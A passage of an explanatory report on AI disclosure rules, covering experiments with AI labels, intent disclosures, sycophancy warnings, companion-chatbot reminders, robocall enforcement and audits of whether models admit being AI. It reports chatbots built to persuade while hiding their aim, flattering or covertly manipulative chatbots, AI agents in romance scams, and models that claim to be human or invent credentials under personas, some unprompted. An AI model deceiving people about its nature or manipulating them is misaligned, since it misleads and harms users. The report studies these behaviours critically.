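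In the prisoner's dilemma, caution toward bots probably cost people money. Those who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.58. This doesn't prove that cooperating caused the higher earnings, but the bots were designed to reward cooperation. The same caution would have been profitable against a bot designed to exploit trusting players.

For sales calls, we don't know whether the product would have been good for the people who didn't buy it. In *Artificial intelligence can improve sales by four times* (2019), Luo argued that chatbots increase consumer welfare because they save labour costs and let companies charge less. That may be true, but a company can also keep the savings, and a cheap product can still be a poor purchase.

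Suppose 100 people would have bought Ana's repair plan from an undisclosed AI, and the notice cuts this to 20, in line with Luo's result. People whose home insurance already covers the repairs would have lost 1,200 euros each, because the plan is worthless to them. For everyone else, the plan is worth 800 euros more than it costs. (Both euro figures are invented.) Whether preventing the 80 sales does more good than harm depends on how many of those 80 people were already insured for the repairs.

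| Share of the 80 who were already covered | Losses avoided | Benefits missed | Net effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | €57,600 | €25,600 | €32,000 better off |
| 40% | €38,400 | €38,400 | No change |
| 20% | €19,200 | €51,200 | €32,000 worse off |

Sales fall by 80% in every row, so a regulator who saw only that figure could not tell whether the notice had saved customers 32,000 euros or cost them that much. These experiments help to estimate how many people act differently because of a notice, but they rarely show how often this prevents harm.

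To study the effect on customers' welfare, researchers would need to find out how well the offer suited each customer before anyone called them. For the repair plan, an independent adviser could check people's existing insurance. The researchers would then randomly assign customers to a human seller, an AI that disclosed it was an AI, or an AI that didn't, all with the same offer. They would need the human seller because a company that can't profitably use a disclosed AI may go back to human staff, who might sell just as many unsuitable plans.

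The results would have to include everyone assigned to a group, even people who hung up at once. The most useful comparison would be between customers whom the plan suited and those it didn't. If the notice reduced purchases by 80% among both kinds of customer, it would only have discouraged people from buying, and its value would depend on how many of the seller's customers needed the plan. If it reduced unsuitable purchases by 80% and suitable ones by only 20%, it would have helped people choose.

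The researchers would also need to follow customers for at least the 12 months of the plan, recording what people paid, which repairs they claimed for, whether they tried to cancel, and whether those who refused the plan bought something better or worse elsewhere. Such long follow-ups are possible. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human debt collectors and tracked borrowers for a year. Borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those whom only humans had called, even though humans had taken over after six days in some cases. The study didn't test disclosure, but it shows that a call's effects can last long after the call.

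Someone who bought a suitable plan may still resent having been fooled, which a financial measure would miss. A study could ask customers afterwards whether they would have wanted to know they were talking to an AI. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that an AI can't ask permission to pass as human at the start of a call, because asking would reveal that it is an AI. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy that allowed it. Some might accept such a policy for restaurant bookings but refuse it for sales calls.

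## Do labels and reminders help people who already know?

Most people who open a chatbot know that it is an AI, so they have no false belief for a label to correct. They may still trust the chatbot too much, accept its arguments too readily or become attached to it. Supporters of labels and reminders hope that people will be more careful if they keep seeing that the chatbot is an AI.

### Disclosing a chatbot's instructions

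Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested this hope in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule began to apply. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, they asked 1,500 UK adults to rate a policy from 0 to 100, chat about it with an AI for two to six rounds, and rate it again. Each person got one of 60 policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. The study's chatbot introduced its case as outreach from a campaign. The researchers instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence, without revealing that persuasion was its goal.

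Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the notices differed. One group saw no notice. Another had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that carried the EU's "AI generated" badge and said their partner was a chatbot, not a person. Banners above and below the chat then repeated the message. The third group's card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, described its method and said it would try to hide its aim.

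| | No label | AI label | AI label, intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Remembered the disclosure | None shown | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Typed an explicit phrase of disagreement | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label made practically no difference, while the fuller disclosure halved the chatbot's influence. The fuller disclosure's estimated effect was protective for all 60 policies.

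An ordinary significance test can't show that a label does nothing, because a small or noisy study can also fail to find an effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat differences of up to 3.7 points as negligible. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is larger than that, in either direction, and rejects it if a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between -3.7 and +3.7. After adjustment for people's starting views, those who saw the label had moved 0.06 points further than those who didn't, with an interval from -1.97 to 2.08. The label may have reduced the chatbot's influence by a point or two, but probably not by four.

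Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but it gave them no new information. In the group without a label, 98% knew what they had been talking to, and 29.5% remembered a label they had never seen. This is very close to the 2% version of the hypothetical sales calls above, in which only 2 people in 100 had anything to learn.

The same figure limits what the experiment can show. Even if the remaining 2% had all taken the chatbot for a human, and a label would have made them completely immune to its arguments, the average shift would have fallen by only about 0.25 points (2% of 12.6), far too little for this experiment to detect. The result is strong evidence that a label doesn't make people more resistant if they already know they're talking to an AI. It provides almost no evidence about someone like Ana, who may take an AI caller for a saleswoman.

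### Would intent disclosure work outside the experiment?

People who had read the chatbot's instructions argued with it more, both in their heads and in what they typed. They found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, though the experiment required everyone to complete two rounds. In real life, many would presumably have closed the window.

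Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure worked, because people saw the aim, the method and the order to conceal as one package. They tested one model and one style of persuasion, on issues they picked because people's views on them were easy to change. They also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and everyone in the experiment was seeing this one for the first time.

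Some people would overlook a notice even before they got used to seeing it. About a fifth of people didn't remember the intent disclosure, even though they had to spend ten seconds on it. Among those who did remember it, the disclosure reduced persuasion by an estimated 8.6 points. If only 30% of visitors to a busy website took in a similar notice, and it affected them just as strongly, the average reduction would be about 2.6 points.

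The disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever deploys the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, because a deployer could report a harmless purpose and pursue another. Even an honest deployer might respond to a disclosure rule by making the chatbot's script pushier. That couldn't happen in this experiment, because the chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen. In the coin-jar experiment, by contrast, advisers knew about the disclosure and exaggerated more.

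Companies and campaigns have little reason to volunteer this information, because people who saw the full disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for organisations that use them. The AI label alone caused no such backlash, so a rule that requires only the label requires the disclosure that does persuaders the least harm.

Whether halving a chatbot's influence protects people depends on what the chatbot is arguing for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from an earlier study, in which GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time under these instructions and 78% under others, which is a good reason for caution. But a health agency that used a chatbot to correct false beliefs about a vaccine would presumably lose influence in the same way, a drawback the researchers acknowledge.

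Disclosing intent should help most when the intent isn't obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research that found disclosing an obvious intent adds little, and Ana already knows that someone selling a repair plan wants her to buy it. She would learn more if a shop's "product adviser" disclosed that it was told to recommend the shop's own brand. On the repair call, it would be useful for her to know the sales method, such as an instruction to mention a deadline that doesn't exist. A seller that had to read that instruction aloud would probably delete it, which would protect Ana even if she wasn't listening.

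The EU already requires something similar of political advertisers, who must label their advertisements, name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to choose their audience, explain the main criteria. Those rules don't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see them as a better model for persuasive AI than a label that only identifies the source.

### Warnings about flattery

A chatbot can also mislead people through sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and take their side even when they are wrong. Earlier experiments found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair a quarrel. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would help.

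Each of the 2,610 participants had been in a real dispute, for example over leaving someone out or interfering in another person's business. They discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat what they had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third group's banner identified the chatbot as AI and warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

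The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). Neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they had been, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

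Suppose Ben has left an old friend off his birthday guest list, and a chatbot assures him that this was perfectly reasonable. With the warning on his screen, he may decide that the chatbot is a flatterer, but he still doesn't phone his friend.

The evidence of no effect on people's judgement is weaker for the flattery warnings than for the AI label in the policy experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, but the data for both warnings were compatible with a reduction of about 0.2 in people's belief that they had been right, so a modest benefit remains possible. They also measured this belief only after the chat, and all four groups talked to the flattering chatbot. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the flattery changed people's minds, or how much damage a warning could have prevented.

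They do cite a similar finding from a separate study by Marvel and Ju, in which warnings didn't stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested much more specific help. Their interface, DISARM, points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. In the test, 488 people in the United States sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

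About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. For the others, DISARM interrupted the chat after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible hidden aim. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

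People with DISARM moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without it. DISARM users rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the other group. Both groups' confidence in their own answers rose by about 11 points.

Users didn't voice much of this resistance. DISARM users went along with the conversation without any pushback in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more often tended to be more influenced. This doesn't prove that arguing back protected people, since those who were harder to persuade may have argued more.

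The largest obstacle to using DISARM elsewhere is that its tags came from the manipulator itself. The chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface took the tags from that plan. No fraudster or pushy seller will provide such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them hardly more often than chance would predict.

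Some of the effect may also have come from the chatbot's instructions, which told it to back off when people resisted. A determined seller might push harder. The researchers tested only one session and didn't test the warning, tags and summary separately. They also worry that a protective interface could make people feel safe talking to a manipulator when they would do better to leave. Their experiment couldn't measure who would have left, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

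### Why did the flattery warning fail?

| Study | What people learned beyond "this is an AI" | Effect on opinions of the chatbot | Effect on its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its aim, method and instructions | Colder and more manipulative | Halved |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | It may agree with you when you are wrong | Slightly less trustworthy | No reliable change |
| Smith and colleagues | The tactic and hidden aim behind particular replies | Much less trustworthy | Down by 78% |

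A difference in prominence can't explain these results. The policy experiment used a compulsory card as well as banners, while Ibrahim's team used only a banner. But the plain AI label also came with a compulsory card and had no effect. The flattery warnings lowered people's trust, so many people must have read them.

Vagueness is a better explanation. People can easily dismiss a warning that a chatbot "may" agree with them as applying to someone else, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. In the policy experiment, by contrast, people knew exactly which opinion the chatbot would push, and DISARM users could see the phrase that was meant to influence them.

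A disclosure may also help only if people can see someone as an opponent. The policy chatbot worked for a campaign that wanted their support, and DISARM revealed an aim that would harm them. But the flattery warnings didn't mention anyone who stood to gain from telling Ben he was right.

What a person gives up by resisting may matter even more. People who resist a campaign's chatbot keep the opinion they started with, but Ben would have to give up a comfortable opinion of himself. He also has no opposing argument to rebut, because the chatbot agrees with him. The warnings didn't make people feel less understood, validated or cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that flattery works partly through those feelings. DISARM users were also discussing personal decisions, but the researchers measured whether they believed a statement about the topic, not whether they thought they had behaved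 well.

A further experiment could separate these explanations by having Ben's banner quote the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to treat his actions as justified. If people who saw it became more willing to apologise, the original warning was probably too vague. If they trusted the chatbot even less but still thought they had done nothing wrong, better wording would be unlikely to help. Developers would then have to change the chatbot itself, for instance by making it ask how the friend might have felt.

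### Disclaimers about mistakes

The most familiar warning on a chatbot is probably that it can make mistakes. A writer on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog doubts that this warning is enough to protect people who respond to a chatbot as if it were human. Todkar (2026) goes further in *The Transparency Trap*, arguing that disclaimers can create overconfidence.

Todkar showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small print or bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people said it had influenced them. Trust in the paragraphs averaged 3.94 out of 5. In written comments, some participants said they saw AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one felt more confident in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

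This reaction is plausible, since we often trust people more when they admit what they don't know. But the evidence for it is a few comments. The experiment didn't compare people's trust with how accurate the paragraphs were, so it couldn't measure overconfidence. Most participants were men, most had a master's degree, and the most common ages were 18 to 34.

The ratings of influence are also hard to interpret, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.40 from people who saw the bold version. They may have assumed there had been a disclaimer, like the people in the policy experiment who remembered a label that wasn't there. More likely, some just chose a number near the middle of the scale. The study gives little reason to think that disclaimers do harm, and no sign that moving them around a page would do much good.

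### The case against reminders

Conversations with companion chatbots can last for months, so some states require periodic reminders that the chatbot is an AI. California requires them only for users the operator knows are minors, although an early version of its bill, SB 243, would have required them for adults too. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed the reminders for adults, and the bill lost some of its support because of this and other cuts.

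Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in February 2026 that reminders may be useless or even harmful. Their opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* draws on research about relationships with chatbots, but they did not test any reminders themselves.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the researchers' view that people in relationships with chatbots understand that their companions aren't human and form strong attachments anyway. Comments from two users in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) fit this view, since both seem to have known what they were talking to. One sometimes preferred "a chatbot" to a real person because it wouldn't judge or abandon them. The other became so attached that they spent hours talking to chatbots, and described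 this as an unhealthy way of coping with loneliness.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that reminders might strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't tease them or gossip about them. They also tend to feel closer to whomever they confide in, including chatbots. Reminding them that no human is listening could therefore lead them to confide more and become more attached.

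This is the least convincing part of their argument. Users who know that the chatbot isn't human already have this reason to confide in it, so a reminder can strengthen the reason only by making the fact more vivid. But a reminder that does that might also make the chatbot's limits more vivid, as lawmakers hope. Reminders could therefore lead users to confide either more or less.

The risk of distress is more serious. Imagine that Nora lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot every evening because she feels that nobody else has time for her. She already knows it isn't human, but a message saying so may remind her how alone she is. Users can get comfort from a companion and also be sad that it is artificial, which researchers call the bittersweet paradox. The Independent notes that someone could then be upset both by whatever led them to the chatbot and by the reminder.

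In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, one user wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that it felt as if there was no one else. The sadness is real, but the quote doesn't show that a reminder caused it. The same study describes users who were heartbroken when a companion seemed less attentive than before, so keeping the illusion intact also has dangers.

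Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's most serious concern is suicide. They fear that reminding a vulnerable person that an AI companion can't be reached in this reality could strengthen a wish to join it. Campos-Castillo cites the final message of a young person who died, which expressed such a wish. We can't tell from one message whether a reminder would have helped, hurt or made no difference. But even a small risk of contributing to suicide is a strong reason to test the wording before requiring millions of people to see it.

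### The case for reminders

People can know something without having it in mind. Nora knows that her companion is software, but may not be thinking about it at one in the morning, three hours into a conversation about her divorce. Like the calorie counts in Starbucks cafés, a reminder could work by drawing attention to a fact at the right moment, even if nobody learned anything new from it. The people who most need a reminder may also be the most likely to stop thinking about the fact that they're talking to software. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews evidence that lonely people attribute more human qualities to AI, as do people whom researchers have told to expect a lonely future.

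A reminder might help by interrupting the user, regardless of what it says. California's reminder must suggest taking a break, which gives the user something to do. If Nora gets up to make tea and then goes to bed, the reminder has worked, even if she never thought about her companion being an AI.

Some people know that a companion is an AI but believe it cares about them, and reminders can correct that belief too. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, argue that users need to hear that companions aren't conscious and can't feel or return affection. New York already requires reminders to say that the companion can't feel human emotion. A proposed law in North Carolina would go further and require companies to explain that the companion is a statistical model that imitates conversation. This would be new information for some users,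 and it might hurt them far more than the words "I am an AI".

The case is stronger for young children, who may not know what they are talking to. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* quotes a 2026 Common Sense Media assessment of AI toys, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". A five-year-old could therefore learn something from a reminder that uses words they understand. The finding doesn't apply to a 15-year-old who set up the companion and chose its personality.

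The two sides disagree most sharply about timing. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, to avoid interrupting harmless ones. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are less likely to do harm in less intense conversations, and want researchers to find out when companies should pause them. A reminder in the middle of Nora's conversation about her divorce would come when she is most attached to the companion, but also most easily hurt.

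Timed reminders avoid this choice but don't solve the problem. Under a three-hour rule, someone who chats for 40 minutes each night never gets a reminder, so reminders go mainly to the heaviest users. If those users are also the most isolated, reminders could help or harm them the most.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have tested periodic reminders on people who use a companion chatbot in everyday life. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. There is also no clear evidence that they cause distress. The experiments with policy chatbots and flattering chatbots make it doubtful that the words "I am an AI" alone would have much effect, but those conversations lasted minutes and involved no relationship.

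Fortune (2026) describes one of the largest causal tests yet of whether AI chatbots can help with loneliness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, including people's wish to discuss problems with the AI between sessions. Neither experiment tested reminders, but the second shows that researchers can vary a chatbot's behavior and follow its users for weeks. It also suggests that a company can affect attachment by changing how its companion chatbot behaves, whatever notice it displays.

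A trial of reminders could randomly assign adult users to one of four versions of the same app. The first would show only an opening notice that the app is an AI, and the second would add a reminder every three hours. The third would give reminders during emotional conversations. The fourth would suggest taking a break or contacting a friend instead of reminding users that they are talking to an AI. If the messages in the second and fourth versions appeared at the same times, comparing them would show whether people respond to the reminder about AI or to the interruption.

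The researchers would need to measure loneliness, dependence and contact with other people, as well as time spent in the app. Lower use would be a poor sign of success if Nora had moved to an app without reminders or stopped confiding in anyone. They would also need to report results separately for isolated users, because a small benefit for most people could hide serious distress among a few. Independent clinicians should be able to stop any version that seemed to be causing harm.

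The state laws that take effect in 2027 may provide evidence sooner, because their reminder intervals differ. Researchers could compare how use and distress change among similar teenagers on either side of a state border. But researchers would need data from the companies, and the comparison would fail if the companies adopted the strictest state's schedule nationwide.

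## Do the rules reach the people who deceive?

An honest company can obey a disclosure rule with very little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that checked its chatbot against Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act. The chatbot already had a name that pointed to AI, an AI icon and an opening message, so the check and the paperwork took about two hours. Some vendors now do this work for their customers. According to Zeeg's *AI agents now disclose themselves at call start* (2026), the company's new phone agents come with a welcome message saying that they are AI. But the customer can edit that message, so a seller who wants to hide the AI can remove the disclosure.

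Fraudsters lose money if they comply with a disclosure rule. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. Scam organisations already use large language models widely, and about 87% of their labour is scripted conversation that AI could take over. The researchers also had 22 people chat for a week with two partners they thought were human, one of which was an AI agent. People complied with the AI's requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human's. The test was small, but it suggests that criminals have good reason to use AI and no reason to disclose it.

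A fine for a missing notice adds little to the risks these people already take. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught. At those odds, the expected cost of even a 15 million euro fine is less than 7,500 euros. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar doubt when he vetoed a 2025 bill that would have required warnings on products capable of imitating real people, questioning whether the warnings would "be sufficient to dissuade wrongdoers" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

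A disclosure rule could still hurt fraudsters indirectly. It might give authorities an easier case to prove, or let phone networks and online platforms block bots that don't declare themselves.

### An easier case to prove

A prosecutor who charges fraud has to show that the caller lied and knew it, but a recording of the call may be almost enough to prove that the AI disclosure was missing, unless the rule also requires proof of intent.

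The closest US example is a ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent. On 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, as CallSphere's *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules* explains. Weeks earlier, a robocall that seemed to imitate President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire residents not to vote in the state's primary. State attorneys general could already pursue robocallers for the scam itself. After the ruling, they could also act solely because the caller used an AI voice, according to techyes' *Fcc robocall ai voices ban*, a repost of a news report from the time.

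The ruling makes cases easier because it requires consent rather than disclosure. A robocaller who announces "I am an AI" still breaks the law without consent. This protects someone like Ana better than a notice would, because the call is illegal before she has to decide anything. But investigators must still find the caller, which the simpler offence doesn't help them do.

Federal efforts to require disclosure have made little progress. The FCC (2024) proposed to define AI-generated calls and require their disclosure, but CallSphere, which sells voice agents, describes the matter as unsettled in 2026. In May the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed a bill that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human and raise some fines.

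In October, the FCC was also considering a conservative group's request to relax its limits on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). One commissioner warned of "a tsunami of robocalls" (Schenck, 2026, *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition*).

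### Blocking calls and accounts

Regulators can also act against the companies that carry the calls. After the New Hampshire robocall, the FCC sent a cease-and-desist order to Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the call. US phone companies must file their plans for stopping illegal robocalls in a Robocall Mitigation Database, and the FCC can shut a company out of US phone networks by removing it from the database (FCC, 2026). In October 2026 the agency ordered providers to block Digital Solutions, which had not dealt with suspected illegal robocalls or corrected its filing (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*). In November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

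This approach can stop a fraudster whom nobody has identified, because the phone company is identifiable and has a business to lose. It works equally well against human scammers, so it doesn't depend on a disclosure rule. But it is far from complete. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports billions of illegal robocalls each month.

A network would have to recognise an AI by its voice to block a call in which the AI did not disclose itself, and mistakes would be harmful. *FEND* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a company's calling agent must work out whether a human or another AI has answered. It treats mistaking a person for a machine as the worse error, and classes a detector as unusable if it catches no AI while staying within a strict limit on such errors.

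As an invented example, suppose a network screens a million calls, 10,000 of them from undeclared AI agents, and blocks those its detector flags. If the detector catches 90% of the AI calls and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones, the network would block 9,000 AI calls and 19,800 human calls. More than two-thirds of the blocked calls would come from people, some of whom might have unusual voices or use a speech aid. *FEND* couldn't establish how errors vary between groups of speakers.

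Online platforms have more information about an account than a phone network has about a call, but they also struggle to catch fake accounts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Meta acted against 1.4 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2024. It also cites a study in which researchers easily created AI-run accounts that the platforms did not detect or remove. A disclosure law gives platforms another reason to delete such accounts, but most major platforms already have policies against bots.

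### Enforcement

The legal commentary and official announcements consulted here record no case under the disclosure provisions of the newer state laws, Article 50(1), or California's BOT Act, which has applied since July 2019. The research did not include a search of court records, so this is weak evidence that no case exists.

The BOT Act's wording would help explain a lack of cases. Before the Act took effect, the litigator Richard Schwartz pointed out in ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* that it names no penalty and no enforcer. It also doesn't grant a private right of action, which would let a harmed person sue under the statute. Schwartz thought a court was unlikely to infer one, because nothing in the Act's history suggested that legislators intended one. A legislative committee had expected enforcement to cost the state tens of thousands of dollars, which Schwartz took to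 mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

The double intent test also leaves little reason to use the BOT Act. Anyone who can prove that a seller hid a bot in order to deceive customers about the goods probably also has an ordinary fraud or misrepresentation claim, which has established remedies. According to Schwartz, that claim would only require further proof that the victim justifiably relied on the false statement. The Act might still support a claim under California's general law on unfair business practices.

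State attorneys general are pursuing AI companies under older consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws instead of new AI statutes, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). For example, Arizona's lawsuit against OpenAI accuses the company of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety, and its main complaint is not a missing AI notice (Arizona Attorney General, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

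In the EU, breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But national authorities will do much of the enforcement, and many were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the European Commission their single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In September, when Article 50(1) had applied for only a month, the Commission sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 companies. These requests concerned safety, security and copyright, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

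Private lawsuits could make disclosure rules easier to enforce against companion chatbot companies. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets people sue for $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum helps people who weren't told that a companion is an AI, because they can rarely put a dollar value on the harm. If a company failed to notify 5,000 users and a court counted one violation for each, the company would owe $5 million, which is enough to attract a law firm. AB 410, California's failed bill, would instead have left enforcement to government lawyers.

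However, lawyers sue defendants who can pay, so a private right of action puts pressure on careless companies and on large ones that cut corners, but a scam compound abroad can ignore it.

### Do AI systems admit what they are?

Even if disclosure rules aren't enforced, a person who suspects they are talking to an AI can still ask whether they are. In a survey of 503 UK adults for *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, 63% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of these experiences involved customer service.

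The researchers then asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Each model was given a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about disclosure. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Even two models from OpenAI differed greatly, with GPT-4o disclosing it 13% of the time and GPT-5.1 86%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.

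The table compares how often systems in three audits acknowledged being AI. The *RealityTest* row covers only the three best text models and the three best speech models.

| Audit | No human role | Human role or persona | Told to hide that it is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | Almost 100% for most | Under 50% for most | Below 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, six best models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |
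| Diep, 16 open-weight models | 99.8–99.9% | 36.2% | Not tested |

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked models how they had acquired their expertise and what its limits were, a milder question than the "are you an AI?" of the other studies. Some models playing a neurosurgeon described medical training they had never had. Adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the neurosurgeon's disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty hardly helped. An honest company can therefore make its agent disclose much more often by adding one sentence, but not reliably.

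Dishonest companies can just as easily tell an agent to hide that it is AI. When Gausen and colleagues put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before such an order, the disclosure rate still stayed below 25%. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight flagship models and found that seven claimed to be human when the task rewarded it, even without being told to. A seller could therefore be running a deceptive agent without having asked for one. Newer models may behave differently, so regulators would have to repeat these tests on the systems companies use.

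People also have to ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. Only 31% of the responses in *RealityTest* did so, even though the researchers had told people to find out. Direct questions were rarest in scenarios that involved deception, such as a dating site, where the question might offend a real match. If 31% of people ask directly, and an agent told to hide that it is an AI answers truthfully 27% of the time, about 8 people in 100 get a truthful answer. This estimate uses the best result in the audit and assumes that everyone is already suspicious.

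An opening notice may not keep an agent honest later. *RealityTest* put up to 20 turns of conversation before the question, and the same model could become more or less truthful depending on the subject. tianpan.co's *Your AI Disclosure Disappeared by Turn Three and Nobody Noticed*, an engineering blog post without measurements of its own, suggests one cause. Long-running agents summarise earlier parts of a conversation to save space, and the summary may leave out the notice. Ana would still have heard it, but the agent might no longer have any record of it. None of these audits tested whether people remember an opening notice after an hour. A company that wants to repeat the notice would do better to have ordinary software display it on a schedule than to rely on the model.

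### What people infer from a missing notice

If honest AI agents disclose that they are AI, people may assume that a caller who discloses nothing is human. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes experiments in which people found unlabelled items more credible when other items carried a warning. This "implied truth effect" persisted even when the researchers explained how the labels worked.

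That inference can be reasonable and still help fraudsters. Suppose Ana gets 100 calls from strangers, 70 from honest humans and 30 from AI agents, 5 of which belong to fraudsters. Without a disclosure rule, none of the agents announces itself. With one, 24 do, and all 5 fraudsters are among the 6 that stay silent. (These numbers are invented.)

| | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls without an AI notice | 100 | 76 |
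| Share of these from humans | 70% | 92% |
| Share of these from AI fraudsters | 5% | 6.6% |

A caller who gives no notice is now more likely to be human, so Ana has less reason to suspect an AI. But such a caller is also slightly more likely to be a fraudster. The total number of frauds hasn't changed, so the rule harms her only if her greater confidence makes her easier to cheat.

The labels also affect trust in honest messages. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. They trusted profiles attributed to AI less, but only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which AI labels reduced trust in headlines even when they were true. None of these experiments involved phone calls, so we don't know how large the effect would be on someone like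 Ana. But they weaken the California committee's hope that notices from honest bots will make people more careful with the rest.

### The free speech objection

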